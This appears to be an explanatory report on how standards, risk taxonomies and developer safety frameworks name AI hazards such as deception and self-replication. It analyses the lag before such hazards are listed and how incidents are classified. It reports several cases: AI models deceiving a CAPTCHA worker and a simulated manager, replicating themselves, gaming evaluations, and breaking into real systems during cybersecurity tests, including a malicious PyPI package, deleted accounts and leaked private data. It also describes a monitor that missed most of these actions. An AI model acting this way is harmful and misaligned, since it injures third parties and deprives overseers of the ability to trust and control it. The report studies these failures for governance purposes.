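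A firm can also have an incident without making a claim. CyberSmart notes that many certifiers include insurance with the certificate, often free. If the data include those policies, some certified firms may rarely claim because they never sought the cover and have forgotten they have it, while uncertified firms had to seek out and pay for theirs. CyberSmart also reports that 80% of the organisations surveyed agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack, but this is the opinion of people who had chosen to be certified.

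The five controls probably prevent some common attacks, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A better test would subsidise certification for randomly chosen firms and compare their incidents with those of similar unsubsidised firms. The insurance figures also provide little evidence about attacks as sophisticated as SolarWinds, which the scheme was not designed to stop.

### Telling the gaps apart

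Investigators can identify which gap was responsible for an incident by asking what would have happened to an organisation that had followed the text in full. If it would have avoided the harm, the problem was compliance. Otherwise, the text either had no relevant control or had one that didn't work.

For SolarWinds, the answer depends on the text. Many victims had a compliance gap because they had not followed NIST's firewall advice. Agencies also had a compliance gap under GAO's seven practices, but closing it would probably have exposed an effectiveness gap, since the tampering checks GAO accepted could not have found the back door.

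Only a coverage gap requires new wording. Closing a compliance gap takes inspection, money or a deadline, and adding controls may widen the gap by giving organisations more to do. HHS found a compliance gap when it audited health care organisations, few of which were meeting its risk analysis requirement. An effectiveness gap requires testing the control itself.

When too few organisations comply with a control, it is also impossible to tell whether the control works. None of the 23 agencies had a process for assessing supply-chain risk across the whole agency, so GAO's review could not show whether such assessments would have helped.

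## Which AI hazards do standards and risk lists name, and when were deception and self-replication added?

ISO's two main AI standards name neither deceptive behaviour nor autonomous replication. NIST included deception in a draft list of AI risks in April 2024 and removed it from the relevant definition three months later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added autonomous replication to their own safety rules within fourteen months of the first public test for it, but all three had dropped or downgraded it by April 2025.

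### What the standards and lists contain

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide that lists desirable qualities instead of hazards. An AI system should be reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy and fair. Organisations work towards these qualities through four functions, named govern, map, measure and manage. A system that lied to its evaluators would fail on several of these qualities, but readers have to make that connection themselves. NIST also includes an open-ended provision advising organisations to identify and track "emergent risks".

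The generative AI profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is more specific. It applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content, and defines twelve risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false content that a system presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
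- loss of privacy
- environmental damage
- bias and overly uniform output
- unhealthy relations between people and AI systems, such as over-reliance
- misinformation and disinformation
- cyberattacks, both with AI and on it
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene or abusive images
- poorly checked components from suppliers

Self-replication is not among the twelve risks in the NIST profile. NIST limited the profile to risks with an "existing empirical evidence base" and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

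NIST did not apply this rule evenly. Its section on weapons begins with what AI may do "in the future" and cites studies in which language models helped little more than an ordinary search engine. The first public test for autonomous replication had also found little ability to do it. Weak evidence didn't keep weapons off the list, so the difference in treatment probably reflects how seriously officials already took each danger.

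ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. An annex lists broad sources of risk, such as the level of automation, a lack of transparency and problems with machine learning. These are conditions that can lead to harm, and none of them is a specific behaviour like deceiving an evaluator.

ISO/IEC 42001, published that December, is the AI counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001. Both combine a required risk process, an annex of controls and certification by auditors. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) note that ISO/IEC 42001 requires systematic impact assessment, but complain that such rules give little guidance on making a term like "fairness" measurable.

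ISO/IEC 42001 leaves each organisation to list its own risks. A frontier developer that identified deception as a risk would have to deal with it, without any change to the standard's text. But a developer that overlooked deception could still obtain a certificate if it documented a plausible assessment of other risks, because the auditor would have no entry for deception to check.

Deception and self-replication arise mainly with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps instead of answering one question at a time. In a keynote for a summit held by ANSI, the US standards institute, Schlenoff traced AI standards up to February 2026 and noted that "no consensus standards yet exist for agents".

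### The MIT repository

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the longest list, comes from researchers rather than a standards body. It collects risks from existing classifications and sorts them into a common scheme. The first version had 777 risks from 43 documents, according to MIT IDE. By October 2026, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) cited 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

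The number of risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository has more than doubled, but its classification scheme has hardly changed. The repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) listed 23 subdomains in December 2024. The researchers have since added a 24th, for risks from several AI systems interacting, according to Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*. The total number of risks counts each source's entries separately, so two documents that both warn about privacy add at least two. The total is therefore a better measure of how much people have written about AI risk than of how many hazards exist.

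Even the reported increases in risk categories are approximate. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced about 200 new categories from nine documents, but the exact totals before and after the update, 1,612 and 1,725, differ by 113.

The repository includes both hazards in its descriptions of broader subdomains. One subdomain covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, with deception and self-proliferation as means they might use. Another covers dangerous capabilities, including both hazards. In the 2025 version, 48% of the source documents dealt with conflicting goals and 25% with dangerous capabilities. These percentages are upper limits for deception and replication, since a document only about persuasion or weapons could count towards the second figure.

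MIT CSAIL reported that even the most thorough AI risk framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks it reviewed. In the 2025 version of the review, the most thorough document covered 19 of 24 risk subdomains, missing about 21%, and the average document covered eight.

Naming a risk in a list also doesn't specify how to test for it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for an auditing company and so have an interest in this argument, give the example of personal data leaks, which seven outside frameworks address. They cite published results for an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It disclosed email addresses in none of the trials when it was shown no example of a leak, in 51% after one example and in 84% after three. An organisation could report any of these figures as its result for the same named risk.

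### A definition that lost deception

NIST published a draft of the generative AI profile on 29 April 2024. National Law Review's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024) reproduces the draft's list of risks. One of them, "Human-AI Configuration", included "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems", misaligned goals, over-reliance and emotional attachment.

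The final definition, approved on 25 July, keeps over-reliance and emotional attachment but omits deception and misaligned goals. The draft and the final version each have twelve categories, and this category has the same title in both, so comparing only the headings would not reveal the change.

NIST still discusses deception of users as part of confabulation. A language model might falsely claim to be human, for example. NIST describes how far such systems can deceive people as an emerging area of study. But it explains confabulation as a natural result of predicting likely words, which accounts for an invented legal citation better than for a system that hides its actions from the people checking it.

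The rule about empirical evidence may explain the deletion, although researchers had already published tests of deception by then. The White House had also named the hazard in its executive order of October 2023, which commissioned the profile. The order defined a class of powerful models partly by their potential to evade human control through "deception or obfuscation". NIST quotes that definition in a footnote, but only up to the part about dangerous abilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

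Politicians can also order the removal of other entries. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework. NIST says a revised version is in progress.

### First descriptions and first tests

Researchers described both hazards long before anyone could test a model for them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot, if badly designed, would try to break into other machines and copy itself, because copies would help it keep winning. He was reasoning about goal-seeking systems in general, and no system at the time was close to being able to do this.

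Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in detail what they called deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). A system might acquire a goal its developers did not intend. If it understands that they will modify it for misbehaving, it has a reason to behave well during training and pursue its own goal later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a similar "treacherous turn" in 2014.

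The first well-known test for replication came with GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, gave early versions of the model a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The center tested whether the model, given a little money and a cloud account, could make more money, set up more copies and protect itself. OpenAI reported that the model was ineffective at this. The testers did not have the final model and had not trained it for the task, so the result was weak evidence of what a determined user could achieve.

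In the same exercise, the model told a well-known lie. It needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. When the worker it approached asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. The model had deceived an outsider, but this didn't show whether a model would mislead the people responsible for it.

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests for such behaviour, addressed that question in November 2023. It had GPT-4 act as a trader at a simulated investment firm, under pressure to improve results. The model received a merger tip that it knew it should not use. In many runs it traded on the tip anyway and then, without being told to lie, gave its manager a different reason. The test showed that a model could deceive an overseer, but because the firm was simulated and the pressure deliberate, it did not show how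 often a model would do so in ordinary work.

Models replicated more successfully in later tests. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models, given suitable tools and told to replicate, made a separate working copy of themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The copies ran on the same computer, so the models did not have to buy computing power, get past another organisation's security or avoid detection. A list that names only "replication" does not specify which of these steps it covers.

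### The companies' own frameworks

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Each company writes its own framework and can change it without a ballot or comment period.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, six months after the GPT-4 test. Under the policy, a model that passed an evaluation for autonomous replication would need stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this threshold with one for the ability to carry out AI research. It kept a test of autonomous software work, but as a checkpoint that would lead to further evaluation. For models above the research threshold, the new version also required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the models pursuing misaligned goals, which covers deception only indirectly.

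OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. The highest risk level for autonomy included a model that could survive and replicate "in the wild" with minimal human instruction. OpenAI set thresholds for each category and promised not to deploy a model, or develop it further, if its risk remained above certain levels.

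OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. The tracked categories became biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a new group of research categories, for risks it thought could cause severe harm but did not yet meet its tests for tracking. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing technology allows, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Research categories have no thresholds that trigger safeguards, and OpenAI undertakes only to study these threats and develop ways to measure them.

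Deception had no category of its own in 2023. The 2025 revision added entries for it to the research categories, the same group to which it demoted replication. These entries were sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in an evaluation from how it would in real use, and undermining safeguards, for which OpenAI gave deception as an example.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 had a capability level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped that level and added a section on deceptive alignment, with levels for a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation of people and kept the levels for undermining human control, still as an exploratory approach.

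Replication therefore served as a threshold for thirteen months at Anthropic, sixteen at OpenAI and nine at Google DeepMind. A reasonable argument for the change is that replication combines skills such as programming, hacking and earning money, so a company that tests for those skills may notice the danger earlier. But a model with moderate skills could conceivably combine them to replicate without crossing any single threshold. Outsiders also can no longer simply ask whether a company has tested for replication and what it found.

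### What counts as an "SI control incident"

In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which defines a type of event instead of listing hazards. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

An SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards must be intended to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight, but they can be implicit, so the operator need not have anticipated every forbidden act. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation.

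"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, the agencies do not treat that action as the primary cause of a control incident.

A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. The usual federal definition of a cybersecurity incident includes events that "imminently" jeopardise information or systems, so the same event could count as a cybersecurity incident but only as a near-miss for AI control.

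The main difference is the position of the computer system. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. The two can overlap, as these invented cases illustrate:

| Event | SI control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent copies itself to another company's server without instruction or permission | Yes | Yes |
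| A criminal directs an agent to do the same | No, because the action was instructed | Yes |
| An agent makes an unauthorised payment from an account it may use for other purposes | Yes, if significant | Not necessarily |
| An agent conceals a failed safety test from its evaluators | Yes, if it significantly compromises oversight | Not necessarily |
| An agent tries to copy itself outside its test environment, but a second barrier stops it after the first fails | Yes, if the first failure was significant; otherwise probably a near-miss | Possibly |

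The definition covers deception and self-replication by their effect on human control, so an incident can fall under it even if no taxonomy lists the hazard. The guidance also comes close to naming self-replication. Under it, developers should watch for channels through which agents could run models unmonitored or copy model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Its weak point is the word "significant", because the agencies list severity scores as future work and two developers could reasonably classify the same act differently. Successful deception is a harder problem, because an agent that misleads its operator about what it did may leave no incident to classify.

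### Gaps in the existing incident guidance

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the August 2012 edition of SP 800-61, NIST's general guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents, after nearly thirteen years. Thirteen months later, NIST held a workshop on what the new edition lacked for AI.

More than 400 people attended the event on 14 May 2026. In its slides, *AI Incident Management*, NIST proposed splitting the work in two. One part would update existing practices for attacks on AI systems, and the other would produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, particularly where these threaten national security or public safety. The old guidance is a natural starting point for attacks on AI, but it fits malfunctions less well, since there may be no intruder to expel and the system under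 investigation may itself have caused the incident.

NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises the areas for future work:

- an update to SP 800-61
- resources to help model developers prepare for incidents
- monitoring and the collection of evidence
- sharing of information about incidents
- clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users

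The last item matters when an agent built by one company does damage while working for another. The developer may understand the model, the deployer holds the records of what the agent did, and the user knows what it was supposed to do.

The joint guidance came out in October, five months after the workshop and before the report on it. NIST and its partners could move that fast because they were issuing voluntary advice. Revision 3 of SP 800-61 took exactly a year to go from draft to final version.

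### The lags compared

The recognition date (R) used here for each hazard is the date of the first well-known public test for it on a leading model, which was March 2023 for replication and November 2023 for deception of an overseer. Like the date used for cloud computing, these are on the late side. A test counts as recognition even if it doesn't find the ability, because experts had to describe the hazard to look for it.

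| Text | Deception first named (T) | T − R | Replication first named (T) | T − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Oct 2024, as misaligned goals | 11 mo | Sept 2023 | 6 mo |
| OpenAI's framework | Apr 2025 | 1 yr 5 mo | Dec 2023 | 9 mo |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Feb 2025 | 1 yr 3 mo | May 2024 | 1 yr 2 mo |
| MIT repository | Aug 2024 | 9 mo | Aug 2024 | 1 yr 5 mo |
| NIST guidance | Apr 2024, in a draft definition | 5 mo | Oct 2026, as copying of model weights | 3 yr 7 mo |
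| ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 | none by Dec 2026 | over 3 yr, unfinished | none by Dec 2026 | over 3 yr 8 mo, unfinished |

If R is instead the first detailed description, every lag for deception grows by four years and five months, because Hubinger and colleagues published in June 2019. The lags for replication grow by about fifteen years, because Omohundro published in 2008. No system that existed in 2008 could attempt replication, so waiting fifteen years to list it did little harm. The case for listing deception in 2019 is stronger than the case for listing replication in 2008, since language models were already improving quickly by 2019.

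The completed lags are mostly shorter than those for cyber threats, which ran from nineteen months to eleven years for cloud services alone. But the comparison is too favorable to AI, because the quick entries are in company policies, a research database and a draft. None of these bound anyone the way SP 800-53 binds federal agencies, and B is blank for every public text in the table.

ISO's lags are short so far. ISO published the first edition of ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, so the committee need not review it until December 2028. If a revision started only then and took three years, deception could enter the text in December 2031, eight years and one month after R. If a three-year transition followed, like the one for ISO/IEC 27001, the full delay would be just over eleven years.

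Absorption lag also ignores what happens after a text first mentions a hazard, a limitation that the cyber cases did not reveal. OpenAI's lag for replication remains nine months, even though the company stopped tracking the hazard sixteen months after first mentioning it. When a text's owner can rewrite it at will, how long an entry lasts matters as much as how soon it appears.

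## Can a list of categories cover AI behaviour that nobody has seen yet?

A list can cover almost any AI failure if its categories are broad enough, but a broad category gives testers little idea what to look for. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The break-ins fitted an existing list of harms reasonably well, but a much more detailed list of risky behaviours, published a few months before the disclosure, had no entry for either of the two faults Anthropic found in its models.

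### Why new behaviour escapes a list

Developers don't design most of an AI model's abilities. They train a model with more data or computing power and then find out what it can do. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) starts from this point in *Algorithmic Black Swans*. Larger models and datasets have enabled AI systems to translate, produce realistic images and answer bar exam questions, and Kolt argues that harms can appear just as suddenly. For example, a tool built to discover drugs designed the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons in less than six hours.

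The writer Nassim Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for an event that nobody expects, has an extreme impact and seems predictable afterwards. Kolt says regulatory proposals such as the EU AI Act mainly target immediate risks, and that companies have little reason to prevent harms spread across society because they don't suffer the consequences. Kolt proposes five forward-looking principles for regulators, including anticipation and experimentation, instead of a longer list of risks.

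The black swan argument is strongest for hazards that nobody has described. Deceptive behaviour and autonomous replication don't fit that description, because researchers described both years before any model could do either, and NIST had even included deception in a draft. Calling a hazard a black swan can excuse a committee that ignored a warning.

A new behaviour can also fall between categories, or into several at once. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) observes that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently because the categories overlap. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, therefore hosts several classification schemes, and nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. This does little harm in a research archive, but in a law the category may decide whether a company has to report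 the incident.

Lists probably also affect which risks people look for. Testing takes time and money, and a company can more easily justify a test for a listed risk than a search for something unlisted. The evidence is mostly indirect. Anthropic had published examples of its models reasoning their way around rules, but it did not closely track the behaviour across its training runs until after the break-ins.

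Unlike most hazards, deception can change when someone tests for it. A toxic chemical is just as toxic when an inspector measures it, but a model that recognises a test may behave better until the test is over. The risk then looks absent even though it is on the list and somebody has tested for it. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Deception* that countermeasures can make this worse by selecting for more covert deception. This could happen if training removes only the lies that developers can detect.

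Chen and colleagues judge deception by whether an AI system's signals lead someone to a false belief, and whether that person then acts in a way that benefits the system. This makes deception easier to put on a list, since nobody has to prove that the system intended to deceive. But a tester must still notice that the belief is false.

### What lists do well

An auditor can check an organisation against a list. Because GAO had a list of supply-chain practices to look for, it could count the ones that US agencies lacked. If it had asked only whether each agency managed its suppliers responsibly, it would have had a separate argument with each one.

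Regulators can also attach duties to the categories in a list. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the EU AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other serious incidents. These deadlines work only if the company can tell which category an incident belongs to.

Categories of harm may cover causes that nobody foresaw. A duty to report deaths applies whether the cause was a faulty sensor or an ability that appeared in training the previous week. This is the best answer to Kolt's argument, but a regulator who waits for the harm learns about the cause too late to prevent the first case.

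### Cause, ability or harm

How well a list copes with new behaviour depends on how its authors organised it.

| Organised by | Example | Most useful for | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | MIT's causal taxonomy, which asks who or what caused a risk, whether on purpose, and whether before or after release | Preventing a repeat | Causes that depend on new technology, and accidents with several causes |
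| Ability or behaviour | The frontier developers' safety frameworks | Testing before release | Systems that fail because they aren't good enough, and ordinary abilities used with poor judgement |
| Harm | The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident | Reporting and liability | Near misses, and hidden behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone |

Lists of technical causes go out of date fastest. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a list based on AI methods, written before the transformer (the design behind today's language models), would now put most incidents under "other". Its maintainers could keep revising the categories, but this year's incidents would then be hard to compare with those of five years ago.

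Accidents also tend to have more than one cause. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) includes a scheme by Hendrycks and colleagues that divides catastrophic risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AI. A badly configured test that lets a reckless model onto the internet fits at least two of these categories.

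A list of dangerous abilities leaves out much of what goes wrong today. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, the largest group is "lack of capability or robustness", with 19.8% of cases. These systems did damage because they performed their tasks poorly. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm came next with 18.2%, followed by fraud and manipulation with 11.8%. But news reports reveal little about concealed behaviour, because journalists can only report what has come to light.

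Many general lists have the same weakness. Golpayegani and colleagues trace many of them to the need to label past incidents, so their categories began as descriptions of those incidents.

Lists of harm are the most durable, because technology changes faster than the ways people get hurt. The OECD's list has four entries:

- injury or harm to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
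- harm to property, communities or the environment

This definition doesn't cover near misses. A model that deceives its developer for a year without hurting anyone would not cause an incident. The harm framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, also includes harms that may yet occur, but someone has to predict them.

### How much do existing lists cover?

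Some lists already appear to cover everything. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorted 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, reported between May and November 2025, into nine types of threat, and every incident fitted.

Huwyler's categories covered every incident, but 88% fell into just two of them, with 81 incidents under "misuse" and 36 under "unreliable outputs". Huwyler defines misuse as the use of AI for unintended, unethical or malicious purposes, which is broad enough to fit most incidents. A list can reach full coverage without distinguishing between hazards, as it would if its only category were "AI caused harm".

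Huwyler reviewed literature up to November 2025, used an incident database to help rank the threats within each type, and then personally tested the finished list on the same database. This did not test the list on later incidents. The nine types do not include deception by a model or autonomous replication. An assessor could still file a model's lie to its developers under unreliable outputs, alongside invented legal citations, and the coverage figure would stay at 100%.

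In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap, although they studied responses to AI failures, not the hazards. They applied MIT's list of measures for reducing AI risk to 6,893 entries from three incident databases, using one news article per entry. They had to add four categories, including legal action, financial measures and denial of responsibility.

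The new subcategories accounted for 37% to 42% of labels, depending on the database, and at least one of them appeared in more than three-quarters of the entries. Part of the gap comes from a change of purpose, because MIT's researchers were listing ways to reduce risk, and denying responsibility does not reduce it. Still, the result shows how much a sensible list can leave out when it is applied to events it was not written to cover.

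The two coverage figures differ mainly because the categories differ in breadth. A fairer test would be to freeze a list, wait a year, and ask people who did not write it to classify the new incidents. They would need to report how many incidents they put in the largest category as well as how many they put in "other", because authors can shrink "other" by making their categories vaguer.

### A list built to be extended

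Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, tried to solve the problem with a list that others can add to. The team, from Amazon, wanted to cover behaviour by which a model serves its own objectives. They drew on theories of deceptive AI, laboratory experiments and incidents that AI companies had reported, and arrived at seven categories:

- reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the intended task
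- deception of users or evaluators
- evaluation gaming, such as hiding an ability during a test
- subversion of controls, such as disabling a monitoring system
- sabotage of safety research
- influence over the people who make decisions
- manipulation of the models that will succeed it

The categories contain twenty subcategories, each with signs that a tester can look for. The list still has overlaps and gaps. Pretending to be less capable in a test appears under both deception and evaluation gaming. Self-replication appears only in the last category, as a way for a model to resist replacement by a newer one. A model that copied itself to a rented server just to finish its work faster would fit that definition poorly.

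To test models against the list, Kumarage and colleagues had AI agents write 1,052 scenarios, such as a strategic game or a job with badly chosen incentives. They gave these to eleven openly available models. Another AI model then judged each response with two checklists of warning signs, one for the visible answer and one for the model's written reasoning. Stronger signs had greater weight:

score = total weight of the signs found ÷ total weight of all the signs on the checklist

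A score above 0.3 counted as a detection. With ten equally weighted signs, a model would have to show at least four.

The rate at which problems were detected ranged from 14% of scenarios for the best model to 73% for the worst. The most common problem was influencing decision-makers, for example by presenting information selectively. The rate fell from 71% to 14% between one GLM version and the next, and from 73% to 31% in the Qwen family.

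Kumarage and colleagues don't know whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising a test. Average rates ranged from 29%, in scenarios designed to show whether a model notices that it is under evaluation, to 57%, in strategic games. The figure for games may be too high, because bluffing may be proper play where players are expected to bluff.

The results also call for caution because the scenarios were single exchanges, which could not show deception that develops over days, and because one AI judge scored all the answers. Two human experts rated a sample of 70 scenarios 2.3 out of 3 for effectiveness on average, compared with 2.9 from the AI reviewers. The ranking of models is probably more reliable than the exact percentages, but a model could still rank higher because it recognised the test.

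### Four break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs for similar cases and described three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it added a fourth that the first search had missed.

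All four cases involved Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in a capture-the-flag exercise, where it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the exercises, which an outside company had built, connected to the real internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case that August in which the model had internet access by design, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

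Claude Mythos 5 tried to win by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, under a name that a fictional employee was due to install. It spent most of its time trying to register an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, less than an hour after publication. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.

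Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. In its written reasoning it called the website real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

An internal research model's target machine shut down after 24 hours. The model then tested whether the internet was real, concluded it was a sealed replica, and broke into another organisation's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Stopping may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the episode from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

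The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to quit the task, but the quit command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times. It also broke into a stranger's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information.

### The break-ins under three lists

MIT's causal taxonomy, Kumarage and colleagues' list of behaviours and the OECD's list of harms were all public before Anthropic disclosed the incidents.

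| Incident | MIT's causes | Kumarage and colleagues' behaviours | OECD's harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and the malicious package | Strains: both people and the model contributed, and the intent is unclear | Strains: seeking unauthorised access is the closest entry | Fits if a break-in counts as harm to property |
| Opus 4.7 and the real company | Strains: the act was deliberate, but the model assumed it had permission | Strains, for the same reason as Mythos 5 | Fits: lost data and a breach of users' privacy |
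| Research model and the "replica" | Strains: the model looked for evidence and misread it | Strains, for the same reason as Mythos 5 | Fits if a break-in counts as harm to property |
| Opus 4.6 and the broken command | Strains: a faulty command kept the model in the exercise | Mostly fails: the model repeatedly tried to stop | Fits: a breach of one person's privacy |

The timing is easy to classify under MIT's scheme, since all four break-ins happened in tests that Anthropic runs before release. The cause is much harder to classify. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own aims or conduct). About six weeks later, it concluded that the models had also shown biased reasoning and recklessness, which put the same break-ins in a different category.

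Experiments on the records led to the change. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the model's session one piece at a time, and they judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. With Opus 4.7, stronger proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model touched the site from 69% to 23%.

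A form that offers only "intentional" and "unintentional" as options can't describe much of this. Mythos 5 meant to publish the package, but Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading itself or anyone else. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

Kumarage and colleagues' list has an entry for gaining access beyond what the model is authorised to have, which fits the break-ins. But that entry belongs to the category for subverting controls and oversight of the model, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. Deception is another possible match. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 that no operator would read its answer, the model admitted possible harm in 27% of replies, up from 13%. The difference looks like concealment, although Anthropic treats it as a sign of bias.

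The list has no entry for biased reasoning or recklessness. It is also based on the assumption that a model will behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 and the research model behaved worse, carrying out real attacks after concluding that their environment was not real.

This gap was avoidable, because anyone compiling a list of behaviours could have included milder examples that Anthropic had already described in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In one example, a model that had called price-fixing unethical went on to justify doing it in a simulated business. Anthropic says the incidents were more severe than anything it had reported before but do not represent a new kind of misalignment.

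The OECD's list fits best because it requires so little detail about how the harm occurred. It would put a break-in by a confused model in the same category as one by a human criminal using AI. If PyPI had blocked the package, there might have been no incident to record, although the model would have behaved in much the same way. The list would help a regulator count victims but would not have helped Anthropic decide what to test.

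### How far does extending a list help?

Kumarage and colleagues say their list isn't exhaustive, but anyone can add a category by giving it a code, and the software that generates tests can use the new category without a redesign. This removes most of the procedure that makes ISO's revisions slow. Somebody still has to notice the behaviour, define it and write a few sample scenarios by hand. An extensible list can therefore shorten the absorption lag, but it can't protect anyone from behaviour that nobody has noticed.

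Anthropic's response shows how short the lag can be. By early September, about seven weeks after it found the first three incidents, Anthropic had built new tests based on them and on the Hugging Face attack, and had added the tests to its standard pre-release checks. An ISO revision can take 80 weeks even when nobody opposes it, though Anthropic needed nobody else's agreement to change its own tests.

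In the test modelled on the break-ins, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. But in every harmful run, the model's reasoning included some description of the situation as fake, which was correct because the test was simulated. The newer models may be more careful, or they may behave differently on a real network, so Anthropic is cautious about the figures.

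Adding an entry to the list also doesn't guarantee that a check for it will work. Anthropic uses a monitoring system to review records of its models' activity for sabotage and extreme recklessness. When run on the Mythos 5 session, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

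## How well do general safety duties reach unnamed hazards?

A general safety duty can cover a new hazard without being amended. American employers have had such a duty since 1970, and OSHA, the workplace safety agency, has applied it to dangers as different as foundry heat and killer whales. But the duty covers only hazards that the employer or its industry already recognises, and OSHA has lost several heat cases because it couldn't prove what the employer should have done. Britain's duty is easier to enforce because the employer has to show that it could not reasonably have done more.

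### When to decide what the law requires

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the economist and law professor Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. With a rule, such as a speed limit, lawmakers decide in advance exactly what people must do, whereas a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards. "Standard" has a different meaning in "ISO standard" and "OSHA standard", so Kaplow's standards are called "broad tests" below.

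A specific rule costs more to write than a broad test, because officials have to study the activity first. But a broad test costs more each time it applies, because companies must guess what it requires or pay for advice, and inspectors and judges then argue about what was reasonable. Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $1,000 per case to follow and enforce, while a broad test costs $1 million to write and $10,000 per case.

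| Number of cases | Specific rule | Broad test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10.1 million | $2 million |
| 1,000 | $11 million | $11 million |
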